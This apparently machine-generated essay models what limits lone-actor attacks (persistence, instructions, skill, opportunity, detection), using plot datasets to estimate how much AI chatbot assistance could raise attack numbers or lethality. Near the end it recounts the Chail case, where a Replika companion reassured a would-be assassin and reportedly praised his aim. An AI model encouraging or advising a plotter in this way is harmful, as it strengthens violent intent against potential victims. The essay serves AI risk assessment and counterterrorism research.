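# What limits lone attackers, and what AI assistance would change

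## What an attack by one person or a small cell depends on

Lone-actor violence is violence that one person plans and carries out without orders from a group. The cases most people remember are among the deadliest. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Brandon Tarrant killed 51 at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. These cases are not typical, because most people who start to plan such an attack never carry it out, and most of those who do kill few people or none. Researchers study these plots largely to help police and intelligence services stop them, but their work can also help assess the risk from AI chatbots. A chatbot answers repeated questions at any hour, so it could in principle advise someone who has no organisation behind him. Whether that would lead to more attacks, or worse ones, depends on what holds such people back without it.

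### Who counts as a lone actor

A lone actor plans and carries out an attack alone and takes no orders, though he often has contacts who share the cause. A small cell is two or three people who plan together without the resources of an organisation.

Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, reviewed 109 sources and found no accepted definition of the term. Researchers disagree about whether the attacker must be strictly alone or may have one or two companions. Some exclude anyone who had outside support, while others would include even a person under a formal chain of command, as long as he attacks by himself. They also disagree about whether the attacker must have a clear political or religious aim or whether a personal grievance is enough.

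In *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016) built a database of 120 European cases that included individuals, pairs and trios, provided that nobody outside gave direct support or directed the decision to attack. Spaaij and Hamm, whose work Kenyon and colleagues review, object that an attack by two or three people is no longer a lone act, and that broad definitions inflate the count and hide differences that matter for prevention. Their objection matters here because a partner can strengthen a wavering intention or bring a missing skill, but can also quarrel, lose his nerve or reveal the plan.

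The number of attackers counted as lone actors depends heavily on the definition. In *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, studied 121 plots. Two thirds involved only one person, but only 14 percent involved a "true" lone wolf, defined as someone with no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face dealings with people he took to be fellow believers. Kenyon and colleagues report with approval a proposal to rate each case on three scales instead of sorting cases into categories: how alone the person was, how much direction he received, and how clear his motive was.

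### Completed, failed and foiled plots

Records of plots miss some of the people who give up early, because they include only cases that have passed a certain threshold. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021, each involving at least one practical step, such as trying to get a weapon or watching a target. Petter Nesser, a Norwegian specialist on jihadism, looks for evidence of an intention, a target and material preparation. He drops a case when all three are uncertain, as he explained in a keynote that appeared as the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*. A person who means to attack but loses interest within a week appears in neither dataset.

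A plot is completed if the plotter carries it out, failed if it breaks down by itself, and foiled if somebody else stops it. Some cases fall between these categories. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) warns that success and failure are often hard to tell apart, and the datasets support this.

If a man acquires a weapon and then decides not to attack, START classifies his plot as failed because the cause was internal to it. Nesser would call it foiled, his term for any plot that ends before launch, whether because of police action, a mistake or a change of heart. Jensen and colleagues are inconsistent. Their list of variables puts a decision to abandon the attack under "failed", but in their results they count a plot as failed only if the plotter tried to use a weapon and could not.

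Researchers differ on how to classify an attack in which a man reaches his target but his weapon does not work. Nesser counts it as launched, because his test is whether the attacker physically tried to hurt the target. Jensen and colleagues count it as failed. START's researchers can code it as both completed and failed, since they allow several labels per plot. They use a separate label, "successful", for plots that achieved the intended violent act.

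The success rate of attacks depends on how success is defined. Jensen and colleagues found that 42.8 percent of property crimes and violent plots succeeded if success means that the perpetrator used a weapon. The figure drops to just over 30 percent if he also had to achieve his immediate goal, such as killing the person he set out to kill. Attack totals can also include attacks that were never completed. The 45 "terrorist attacks" of 2025 in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) comprise 22 completed attacks, 3 failed ones and 20 that the authorities list as foiled.

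### Five conditions

*Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2025) calls the tendency of plots to derail "plot attrition". It helps to divide that attrition by cause. An intention ends in a completed attack only if five conditions all hold.

- **Persistence.** The person keeps to the intention through the delays, doubts and setbacks of preparation.
- **Adequate instructions.** He knows enough about what his chosen method requires. For some methods that is a great deal, and for others next to nothing.
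- **Practical skill.** He can actually do it. Part of this is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice or demonstration and is hard to pass on in writing.
- **Opportunity.** He has access to a weapon and to a target that nobody is effectively protecting.
- **Escaping detection.** Nobody learns of the plan and stops it in time.

The closest parallel in the published data is START's division of a plot into stages: communicating intent, trying to acquire capabilities, practicing and training, choosing a target and method, and carrying out the attack. These stages do not correspond exactly to the conditions, since they describe what a plotter is doing at a given moment rather than what he needs. A plotter can attract notice at any stage. The stages do not always come in order, as START's researchers point out; some plotters choose a target before they look for the means.

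### The multiplication model

Let N be the number of people who form the intention to attack. The expected number of completed attacks is then

attacks = N × P(persistence) × P(instructions) × P(skill) × P(opportunity) × P(undetected)

where each probability applies only to the people who have met the conditions before it. P(skill), for example, is the share with enough skill among those who have persisted and have adequate instructions. For simplicity, each person makes at most one attack and acts alone.

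If something raises one of the probabilities from p to q and the others don't change, the number of attacks is multiplied by q/p. Because no probability can exceed 1, easing one condition can multiply the number of attacks by at most 1/p. For example, if nine in ten people already have adequate instructions, better instructions can increase the number of attacks by at most about 11 percent. If only one in ten persists, greater persistence could multiply the number by up to ten.

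The following numbers are invented. They are not estimates of anything and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Invented probability | People remaining out of 1,000 | Most that easing it could multiply attacks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Instructions | 0.8 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Skill | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| Opportunity | 0.6 | 24 | 1.67 |
| Undetected | 0.3 | 7.2 | 3.33 |

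A thousand people who intend to carry out an attack produce 7.2 expected attacks. Giving all of them perfect instructions raises that number to 9.0, while doubling persistence from 0.1 to 0.2, with the instructions unchanged, raises it to 14.4.

An advisor could have several effects at once. In this example, it makes instructions perfect and keeps a few more people going, which raises persistence from 0.1 to 0.12. But the plotters who consult it leave traces, or attempt more than they otherwise would have, so the chance of staying undetected drops from 0.3 to 0.24. The result is 8.64 attacks, fewer than with perfect instructions alone. Better instructions multiply the total by 1.25 and the greater risk of detection multiplies it by 0.8, so these two effects cancel exactly. The entire increase from 7.2 to 8.64 comes from the small change in persistence.

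A bottleneck is the limit whose easing would most increase the number of completed attacks or the harm they do. The ceiling of 1/p helps to find it, mainly by ruling out conditions that nearly everyone already meets. The condition with the lowest probability, persistence in the example, has the most room to improve, but an advisor would not necessarily ease it. In practice, a limit with a tenfold ceiling that no advisor can ease matters less than one with a twofold ceiling that an advisor can readily ease. Finding the bottleneck therefore requires knowing how often each condition stops people now and how far advice could change that. Case records provide evidence of the first. Evidence of the second, if available at all, comes from experiments and from plots in which somebody did give advice.

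### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula is true by definition, because the probability that five things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. It relies on an assumption about the world only when someone changes one number and leaves the others fixed, and there are good reasons to think the others will change too.

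One reason is that people who lack one thing tend to lack others. In the example, 20 of the 100 persistent people have no adequate instructions. The figure of 9.0 attacks assumes that, once instructed, half of those 20 will have the skill, the same share as among the 80 who found instructions by themselves. But people who could not find out what to do may also be worse at doing it. If only 2 of the 20 have the skill, perfect instructions yield 7.56 attacks, so most of the apparent gain disappears.

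The conditions also affect one another within a single plot. Nesser, in the University of Oslo keynote, cited a 2016 study of European jihadist plots in which single actors went undetected in 57 percent of cases and groups in 26 percent. Companions may add resolve and skill, but they come with a greater risk of discovery. Jensen and colleagues found that plots succeeded more often when the perpetrators had denser networks of contacts, but less often when they engaged in recruitment.

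According to a summary of research on terrorist planning from IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, planned incidents failed more often when they were more sophisticated, involved more preparatory acts and took longer to plan. This may be because each preparatory act gives other people another chance to notice. It may equally be because difficult plans both take longer and are more likely to fail. The correlation doesn't establish which explanation is right, but under either one, advice that leads a person into a more elaborate plan changes several probabilities at once. Searching for instructions can also expose a plan. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who planned in September 2025 to attack a public figure and were detected through their internet searches for instructions.

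People who lack adequate instructions may also switch to a method that needs fewer, but the formula counts them as dropping out. Jensen and colleagues describe a recent shift towards unsophisticated attacks, and Europol's figures for 2025 fit that description: lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nearly all with simple and accessible means. Suppose half of the 20 uninstructed people in the example switch to a method they already understand and do as well as the others at the later steps. The starting figure is then 8.1 attacks rather than 7.2, and perfect instructions add 11 percent instead of 25. The easier it is to switch, the less a lack of instructions limits the number of attacks, though it may still limit the harm they do.

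The formula leaves out how much harm each attack does. Total harm is the number of completed attacks multiplied by the average harm of each. If the 7.2 attacks kill two people each on average, the total is 14.4 deaths. Doubling either the number of attacks or the average deaths per attack raises the total to 28.8. An advisor could therefore do great damage by making attacks more harmful, even if it never produced an additional one.

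Average casualty figures hide wide variation between attacks. In the data of Jensen and colleagues, a successful violent attack caused 1.7 deaths and 8.6 injuries on average. START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders* (2023) covers American plots meant to kill or injure at least four people. Its breakdown by ideology includes 101 plots that neither failed nor were foiled. Of these, 33 caused fewer than four casualties, 43 caused four or more casualties but fewer than four deaths, and 25 killed four people or more. In Europe, Ellis and colleagues found that right-wing attackers accounted for 24 percent of the 72 attacks launched between 2000 and 2014 but for 48 percent of the deaths. Their data include the 2011 attacks in Norway, where one man killed 77 people, which greatly raises the second figure.

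The number of attacks and the number of deaths can move in opposite directions. According to Europol, completed attacks in the European Union fell from 34 in 2024 to 22 in 2025, while deaths rose from five to six. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that monitors extremism, counted 27 percent more attacks and disrupted plots in 2025 than in 2024, and 316 percent more deaths. When totals are this small, a handful of events can produce such a jump, so a single year's death toll is weak evidence that attackers in general have become more capable.

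Finally, the model takes N, the number of people who intend an attack, as given. Intention is narrower than sympathy, and Jensen and colleagues distinguish radicalisation, the adoption of extreme beliefs, from mobilisation, the move from intent to preparation. But an AI advisor that a person talks to every day might affect whether he forms the intention at all, by encouraging a grievance or talking him out of one. Europol reports that extremists already use chatbots to boost recruitment and spread propaganda, though it does not estimate how many people this has won over. Raising any one of the five probabilities, p, can multiply the expected number of attacks by at most 1/p, but no such ceiling applies to N. If N grew from 1,000 to 1,250 and nothing else changed, the expected number of attacks would rise to 9.0, the same number that perfect instructions for everyone would produce.

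## What records of completed, failed and foiled plots show

Records of past plots can supply some of the numbers that the multiplication model needs. Jensen and colleagues built one of the most detailed datasets, PIRUS-Plots. They took 2,623 people from an existing database of extremists who had radicalised in the United States, and used court records, news reports and other public sources to work out which crimes each had planned between 1990 and 2021.

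The resulting 1,433 crimes include 232 financial crimes, such as tax fraud or sending money to a terrorist organisation, 243 property crimes whose perpetrators took steps to avoid hurting anyone, and 284 violent plots against fewer than four people. The remaining 674 were mass-casualty plots, in which the perpetrators intended to kill or injure at least four people or did so. Groups were responsible for many of the crimes, but the share committed by people acting alone rose from 38 percent in 1990 to 2000 to 71 percent in 2011 to 2021.

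### How often American plots succeed

About 70 percent of plots fail, meaning that they end without the use of a weapon, whether or not the police stopped them. This figure is based on 1,532 pairings of a person with a violent plot, so a plot with ten members can count ten times and a lone actor's plot only once. The plot got as far as the use of a weapon in 30 percent of the pairings and achieved its immediate goal in 19 percent. The failure rate is lower if each plot counts once and property crimes are included. Jensen and colleagues counted this way to get the 42.8 percent success rate mentioned earlier.

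The share of property crimes and violent plots that achieved their immediate goal also fell, from 48.4 percent in 1990–2000 to 25.1 percent in 2001–2010, and was 25.4 percent in 2011–2021. Jensen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the expansion of counterterrorism after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, and partly to a change in what extremists were trying to do. Property crimes, 76 percent of which achieved their goal, shrank from a third of the dataset to a tenth, while mass-casualty plots, only 9 percent of which succeeded, grew from a third to more than half.

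That change in the mix is enough to explain roughly three quarters of the decline. If each type of plot had succeeded at its 1990–2021 average rate in every decade, the overall rate would still have fallen from about 43 percent to about 26 percent. Better enforcement may explain some of the rest. Jensen and colleagues found that among violent plots, after adjusting for other factors, the odds of achieving the goal were 78 percent lower after 2002 than before. The falling success rate is therefore poor evidence that American plotters have become less capable.

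### Where mass-casualty plots stop

Of every 100 mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots, about 64 were foiled. In another 8, the perpetrators tried and failed to use a weapon. They used one in the other 28, but only 9 of those attacks killed or injured at least four people.

About 36 percent of the plots were not foiled, and 77 percent of those led to the use of a weapon. By the 1/p rule, the number of attacks could grow at most 2.8-fold if no plots were foiled and at most 1.3-fold if no attempts failed. Only a third of the attacks in which someone used a weapon caused at least four casualties, so attacks on that scale could triple without any increase in the total number of attacks. That estimate is shaky, because two thirds of the completed plots in START's separate study of mass-casualty offenders caused at least four casualties. At that rate, the number of such attacks could rise by only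 about half.

The ceilings also assume that plotters who were stopped would have done as well as those who were not, which is hard to check. They do not separate a lack of instructions from a lack of skill. Jensen and colleagues put attempts that failed through "operational error" or "weapon failure" into a single category, which includes both attackers who never understood their method and attackers who understood it but could not carry it out.

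### What the successful plots had in common

In a chapter called "Who Succeeds?", Jensen and colleagues use logistic regression, a method that estimates how strongly each feature of a plot goes with success when the other features are held constant. The model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the plot succeeds and each x describes one feature, for example 1 if the target is lightly protected and 0 if it isn't. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio, the number by which the first feature multiplies the odds.

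An odds ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of success by 10, although Jensen and colleagues sometimes word their odds ratios as if they multiplied the probability. If a plot has a 10 percent chance of success, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 9, or a chance of about 53 percent.

The table shows the main results for violent plots. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

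| Feature of the plot | Odds ratio for using a weapon | Approximate 95% interval | Odds ratio for achieving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator acquired a weapon | 9.93 | 2.6 to 38 | 3.49 |
| Soft target | 3.00 | 1.4 to 6.7 | 5.17 |
| Each additional extremist contact | 1.26 | 1.02 to 1.56 | 0.99* |
| Perpetrator acted alone | 2.14* | 0.8 to 5.8 | 0.71* |
| Perpetrator trained for the plot | 0.81* | 0.3 to 2.0 | 0.65* |
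| Mass-casualty plot | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Bombing or assassination | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Informant knew of the plot | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Civilian tipped off the police | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.35 | 0.08 |

A soft target is one that the public can reach easily, such as a business, a school or a place of worship. Jensen and colleagues also count police officers as soft targets, because they work in the open. Hard targets include military bases and government buildings. The difference between soft and hard targets is one of the more robust results, since it holds for both measures of success.

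According to the report's summary, plots involving hard-to-get weapons or hard targets were 82 percent less likely to succeed. But the variable behind that number records only whether the plot was a bombing or an assassination, so it combines the difficulties of obtaining a weapon, making it work and reaching a guarded person. These are separate conditions in the model, and an advisor might ease one without affecting the others.

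Perpetrators with more extremist contacts were more likely to get as far as using a weapon, with each contact raising the odds by 26 percent. Jensen and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that networks spread knowledge and tactical expertise. But contacts might equally provide encouragement or a reason not to back out. If expertise were the main benefit, contacts should also help perpetrators achieve their goals, but the odds ratio for that is almost exactly 1, which indicates almost no association. This is only a hint, but the results fit greater persistence at least as well as greater skill.

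Neither training for the plot nor military experience had a clear effect on either measure. The interval for training runs from a third of the odds to double, so the regression can't show whether training matters. It also can't show how instructions rank against the other limits, because it has no separate variable for instructions. The closest variable is a broad category of suspicious behaviour before an attack, which combines acquiring expertise with photographing a target and gathering materials.

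The largest estimates are also the hardest to interpret. If an informant knew of a plot, a 30 percent chance of success fell to about 3 percent, and a tip from a civilian had a similar effect. But a timely tip is often what ends the plot, so these variables partly describe the outcome they are supposed to predict. This probably helps explain why the model fits so well. It ranks a successful case above an unsuccessful one almost 95 percent of the time, but someone assessing a plotter beforehand would not know whether a neighbour was going to call the police.

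The finding on weapon acquisition has much the same problem. When the police stop a plot early, they arrest someone who hasn't got a weapon yet, so being unarmed is partly a sign of having been caught early. Some of the odds ratio of 9.93 must therefore reflect how far the plot had progressed. Even taken at face value, the ratio would not show that weapons are the bottleneck. Perpetrators had acquired a weapon in 86 percent of the pairings, so arming all the others could raise the number of successes by at most 17 percent. That ceiling doesn't account for people who gave up because they couldn't get a weapon and so never entered the dataset, or for the extra harm that a different weapon might have done.

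### Lone actors in Europe

The European database of lone actors, pairs and trios gives a closer look at small-scale violence because it excludes large groups and financial crimes. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 120 perpetrators in the database were behind 98 plots in 30 countries between 2000 and 2014. They launched 72 of these, but 76 percent of the plots killed nobody, and 58 percent caused no deaths or injuries.

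Those percentages include the 26 plots that never reached an attack, so they understate how deadly the launched attacks were. About a third of those attacks killed someone. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Patterns, Lethality, and Policy Imperatives*, Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir report a similar share for a larger and newer collection. Of 923 lone-actor attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024, 28 percent killed at least one person. The collection includes only attacks that were carried out, and half of them took place in Israel and Palestine, so the two figures agree less closely than they appear to.

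The European plots killed an average of 1.99 people each and injured 4.58. Without Anders Breivik's attacks of July 2011, the averages fall to 1.22 deaths and 2.13 injuries. Breivik caused about 39 percent of the deaths in the database.

The 73 percent launch rate is much higher than the American figures. The plotters may have been more capable, but the difference more likely reflects how the cases were collected. Ellis and colleagues relied on public sources and acknowledge that they will have missed plots, especially those that the plotter abandoned or the authorities disrupted early. Reporting also differs between countries, and some treat as hate crimes what others would call terrorism. Great Britain accounts for 38 of the 98 recorded plots, and ten of the 30 countries have none.

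### Lone attackers, pairs and groups

*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) draws on British prison and probation files, a rare alternative to public sources. It uses specialist risk assessments of 143 people convicted of extremist offences and sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Of the 44 who acted alone, 30 percent completed their plan, compared with 40 percent of the 20 who acted in pairs and 41 percent of the 79 who acted in groups (Nottingham Trent University, *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, 2024).

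The university concludes that lone actors were the least effective. But only 13 of the 44 lone actors (30 percent) completed their attacks, and with numbers this small, the gap of 11 points between lone and group attackers could easily be chance. The lone actors' rate may also be too low, because attackers who die at the scene are never convicted and so are missing from the data, whereas a group may leave survivors to prosecute. Cengiz and Karademir found that the attacker was killed or died by suicide in 37 percent of the attacks they studied. Deaths were most common in Israel and Palestine, so the British share is probably much lower. If it were 37 percent, adding the missing attackers would raise the lone actors' completion rate from 30 to about 40 percent, eliminating the difference.

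Results from other datasets differ. In the European database, people acting alone launched 60 of their 79 plots, pairs 6 of 12 and trios 6 of 7, with no steady trend by group size. The American regression found no clear effect of acting alone. START reported that 63.2 percent of "lone wolves" and possible lone wolves among American jihadists had some success, compared with 25 of all 121 plots (about 21 percent).

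Some of that contrast probably comes from START's definition, which excludes anyone who deals face to face with supposed fellow believers. That rules out plotters who meet an undercover officer posing as a sympathiser. Their plots almost always end in arrest, so the definition removes many of the plots most certain to fail. It is still plausible that isolation protects a plotter from discovery, but this comparison does not measure how much.

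### The newest figures

PIRUS-Plots ends in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, so it describes what plotters managed without them. The newest full-year figures cover 2025, but none directly continues the older series.

In the European Union, 59 percent of recorded attacks were completed in 2024 and 49 percent in 2025. For 2024, Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 34 completed attacks, 5 failed ones and 19 foiled ones. Completion rates in 2025 differed widely by ideology. Left-wing and anarchist attackers, who mostly damaged buildings and vehicles and hurt nobody, completed 11 of their 12 attacks, while jihadists completed 9 of 24. Completed jihadist attacks rose from six in 2024 to nine in 2025, although completed attacks across all ideologies fell by a third.

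National differences are just as large. According to Europol, France reported 11 of the 20 foiled attacks in 2025, and Italy reported 10 of the 22 completed ones. Member states decide under their own laws what counts as terrorism, so a change in one country's practice could move the European rate by several points.

*Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) covers 2,976 premeditated crimes from 2023 to 2025. It is broader than PIRUS-Plots because it also includes school and workplace attacks and mass violence that grew out of personal grievances. Of these crimes, 42.3 percent were foiled and 26.2 percent caused casualties, according to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S.* Terrorism made up a minority of the total, with 256 plots and attacks in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 332 in 2025, according to START's *August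 News*.

Even the number of events in a single year is uncertain. START counted 332 terrorism events in 2025, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots linked to known extremist movements, online radicalisation and similar influences. START's figures show a rise from 2024 to 2025 but not its cause, so they can't be used to tell whether chatbots contributed.

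### What the records leave out

PIRUS-Plots includes a plot only after somebody has taken a practical step, so its most important omission is the many people who give up before then. Its failure rate of 70 percent does not count them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people intend an attack, 900 give up before taking a practical step, and 30 of the remaining 100 go on to use a weapon. The dataset would show a success rate of 30 percent, although only 3 percent of those who intended an attack carried one out. Lack of persistence would be by far the strongest limit on attacks, but the dataset would not show it.

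Some plots are missing from public records because governments keep them secret. CST, a British charity that protects Jewish communities and tracks terrorist plots, says the police and the security service MI5 publish running totals of foiled plots but don't list each one, so researchers cannot check the totals or learn how far each plot had got.

Sting operations have the opposite effect, because they add cases. In START's data, 12 of the 42 plots that reached the final stage had been known to the authorities since the plotter first spoke of his intention. In most of these, undercover officers supplied an inert weapon and waited for the plotter to use or collect it. These plotters are recorded as reaching the final stage, but on their own they might never have found a weapon, or might have lost interest. Critics describe some of these operations as entrapment, and a similar problem arises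 in using them to study what limits lone attackers, because the officers provided things whose absence might have stopped the plotter.

Informants were aware of the plot in 547 of the 1,532 American pairings, which puts a rough limit on the effect. Leaving out all 547 would raise the share in which the perpetrators used a weapon from 30 percent to at most 46 percent. The share for unassisted plots presumably lies between these figures, since some of the people informants reported would have gone ahead anyway.

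Interception also hides the other limits, because a plotter whom police arrest in the first week never gets to show whether he could have followed instructions or handled a weapon. Only 6 of START's 121 plots failed purely through something the plotters did themselves, while outsiders wholly or partly foiled 82 percent. These figures may understate how much incompetence matters, because in 44 of the 114 plots with enough information, the plotter had got no further than voicing his intention or trying to acquire the means. Judging how much an advisor could help would require knowing how many of those 44 would have failed without outside intervention, which is unknown.

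Deaths are even harder to learn from, because a few attacks cause so many of them. Ellis and colleagues found that attackers with military training killed an average of 2.29 people, compared with 1.47 for those without. The untrained group includes Breivik, and excluding him lowers its average to 0.68. Trained attackers then appear more than three times as deadly as untrained ones, rather than about one and a half times.

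His attacks are a single event among 98 plots, so the true frequency of such attacks could be anywhere from a few in 10,000 plots to about 5 in 100. If a new influence doubled a frequency of 1 in 100, researchers would need roughly a thousand further plots to have a good chance of detecting the change. The European database records six to seven plots a year, and at that rate collecting a thousand would take about 150 years.

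## Persistence: why most people who threaten violence never attack

Far more people approve of political violence than take part in it. In *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2013) describe this gap with two pyramids, one for radical opinion and one for radical action. The opinion pyramid starts with people who do not care about the cause, followed by sympathisers, people who think violence is justified, and, at the top, people who feel a personal duty to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and some join in violence for revenge, love or excitement without first holding radical opinions.

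McCauley and Moskalenko used opinion polls to estimate how many people who approve of violence go on to commit it. In July 2005, just after the London bombings, 5 percent of 500 British Muslims told pollsters that further suicide attacks in Britain would be justified. Britain had about a million Muslim adults, so 5 percent was about 50,000 people. By McCauley and Moskalenko's count, police had made only several hundred terrorism-related arrests since September 2001, which suggests that about one in a hundred of those who justified such attacks had moved to violence. American polls gave a similar ratio. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), McCauley and Moskalenko later wrote more generally that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

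The estimate is rough. Five percent of 500 is 25 people, so sampling error alone puts the number who think an attack is justified anywhere from about 30,000 to 70,000, and arrests are an imperfect count of people who turned to violence. The estimate also doesn't measure persistence, because someone can tell a pollster that an attack is justified without intending to carry one out. In the multiplication model, most of the 99 percent were never counted in N, the number of people who intend an attack, so we can infer little from the figure about how many of those who do intend one give up.

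A threat is better evidence of intention, but it can also be an end in itself. Clayton Waagner, an anti-abortion extremist whom McCauley and Moskalenko describe, twice shut down clinics across the United States with threats. It is hard to find out how many people who make threats go on to attack, because most studies start with attackers. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) examined 33 lone attackers in Europe and North America and found that 29 had revealed their extremist convictions to others. This doesn't show that people who reveal such convictions usually attack, because thousands of others may have voiced the same convictions and done nothing.

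People who stop short have not necessarily lost their resolve, either. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few act. They cite Humam al-Balawi, who called for jihad online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then attacked a CIA base in Afghanistan. It is hard to tell from outside whether an inactive extremist has lost his resolve or is waiting for an opportunity.

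### How long preparation lasts

Lone attacks are seldom spontaneous, but most don't take years either. According to Lindekilde and colleagues, most lone actors strike once they have rudimentary means. At least 25 of the 33 attackers in their study did some planning, and only about two acted on the spur of the moment. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, a study of British cases, found that the vast majority showed escalating intent to act before their attack or arrest. Neither study includes people who began to prepare and quietly stopped, so they can't show how common hesitation is.

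Each extra month of preparation gives a person another chance to quit. If a fixed share h of those still preparing gives up each month, the share of the original group still committed after t months is (1 − h)^t. The values of h in this table are invented.

| Share giving up each month | Still committed after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 38% | 14% |
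| 20% | 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 25% | 75% | 18% | 3% |

If encouragement lowers the monthly dropout rate from 20 to 15 percent, only 6 percent more people remain after one month, but about twice as many remain after a year. If discouragement raises the rate from 20 to 25 percent, fewer than half as many remain after a year. A companion, human or artificial, should therefore matter most for long plans and hardly at all for an attack that someone prepares in a few days. These figures assume a constant dropout rate, but the least committed people probably leave first, in which case encouragement would have most of its effect early on.

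### Triggers and companions

Planning often starts after a particular event. Lindekilde and colleagues compared 23 attackers who were well integrated in extremist circles with 10 erratic ones whom such circles kept at a distance. Their table lists a trigger event for 13 of the 23 and 4 of the 10, although their text swaps the percentages. They had expected triggers to matter more for the erratic group, but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. Triggers can be public or private, and the two can coincide. Omar el-Hussein, whose shootings in Copenhagen in 2015 killed two people, had recently left prison and asked social services for help, which he did not get. He attacked shortly after the shootings at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris.

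Commitment also depends on other people. McCauley and Moskalenko point to research on American soldiers in the Second World War, who were motivated in combat much less by medals or democracy than by not wanting to let down their comrades. A lone attacker has no comrades and could leave the sacrifice to somebody else, so his persistence is hard to explain.

Part of the answer is that few lone attackers are wholly alone. Vera Zasulich, who shot a Russian governor in the 1870s, had drawn lots with a friend to decide which official each would kill. Of the 33 attackers that Lindekilde and colleagues studied, 25 had ties to radical people or groups, and 29 had encountered justifications or encouragement for violence, but only ten had help with their preparations. This pattern fits the hint in PIRUS-Plots that extremist contacts sustain people more than they teach them. Exposure to encouragement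 is a loose measure, though, since many others in the same circles presumably heard the same talk and did nothing. Members of armed groups have also encouraged attackers abroad through online messages.

### Breivik and Kaczynski

Anders Breivik and Theodore Kaczynski both spent years planning and preparing, mostly or entirely by themselves. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, killed three people in a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995. He wanted to bring down industrial society, which he believed was destroying human freedom. His resolve lasted until he was caught, after his brother recognised his ideas in a published essay.

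McCauley and Moskalenko describe people like Kaczynski as "disconnected-disordered", meaning loners with a grievance, some experience of weapons, little to lose and often depression. They contrast this with a "caring-compelled" type, socially connected people like Waagner whose sympathy for victims pushes them to act.

Breivik looked for companions. Lindekilde and colleagues place him among people who repeatedly approach extremist circles and are rejected because of traits such as narcissism or a domineering manner. He saw himself as defending Europe against Islam and multiculturalism, and he used his attacks to publicise a tract of about 1,500 pages. Kaczynski also wanted readers. An imagined audience may have sustained both men as comrades sustain soldiers, though that is a guess from two cases.

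Neither man needed a chatbot to persist. If chatbots do increase persistence, they should do so mainly among people with weaker resolve, who now give up and leave few records.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

Detailed accounts of people who gave up are scarce, but the case of Jaswant Singh Chail is unusually well documented. On 25 December 2021 Chail, then 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and surrendered to a police officer. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes the months leading up to that day.

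Chail's accounts of how long he had been planning differ. His journal dated the idea to his school days, but he may have rewritten entries to fit a story. He told one psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, and another that he had planned for two to three months. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. He didn't join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December, when he started exchanging messages with a companion called Sarai. He had the chatbot for the last 23 days of a plan that was already months old.

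Some of the chatbot's replies discouraged Chail and others encouraged him. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die achieving his purpose, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 22 December he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it reassured him. Two days later it replied that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. The prosecution also described exchanges that Hilliard did not quote. In these, according to the Irish news site The Journal, the chatbot praised his aim and expressed confidence that he could achieve it.

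Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought the chatbot, Sarai, might have strengthened his intentions. Dr Brown, who oversaw his care in hospital, believed loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings had left him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming might have reinforced what he already meant to do. Chail told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai, so the chatbot filled the role of a companion who knew his plan.

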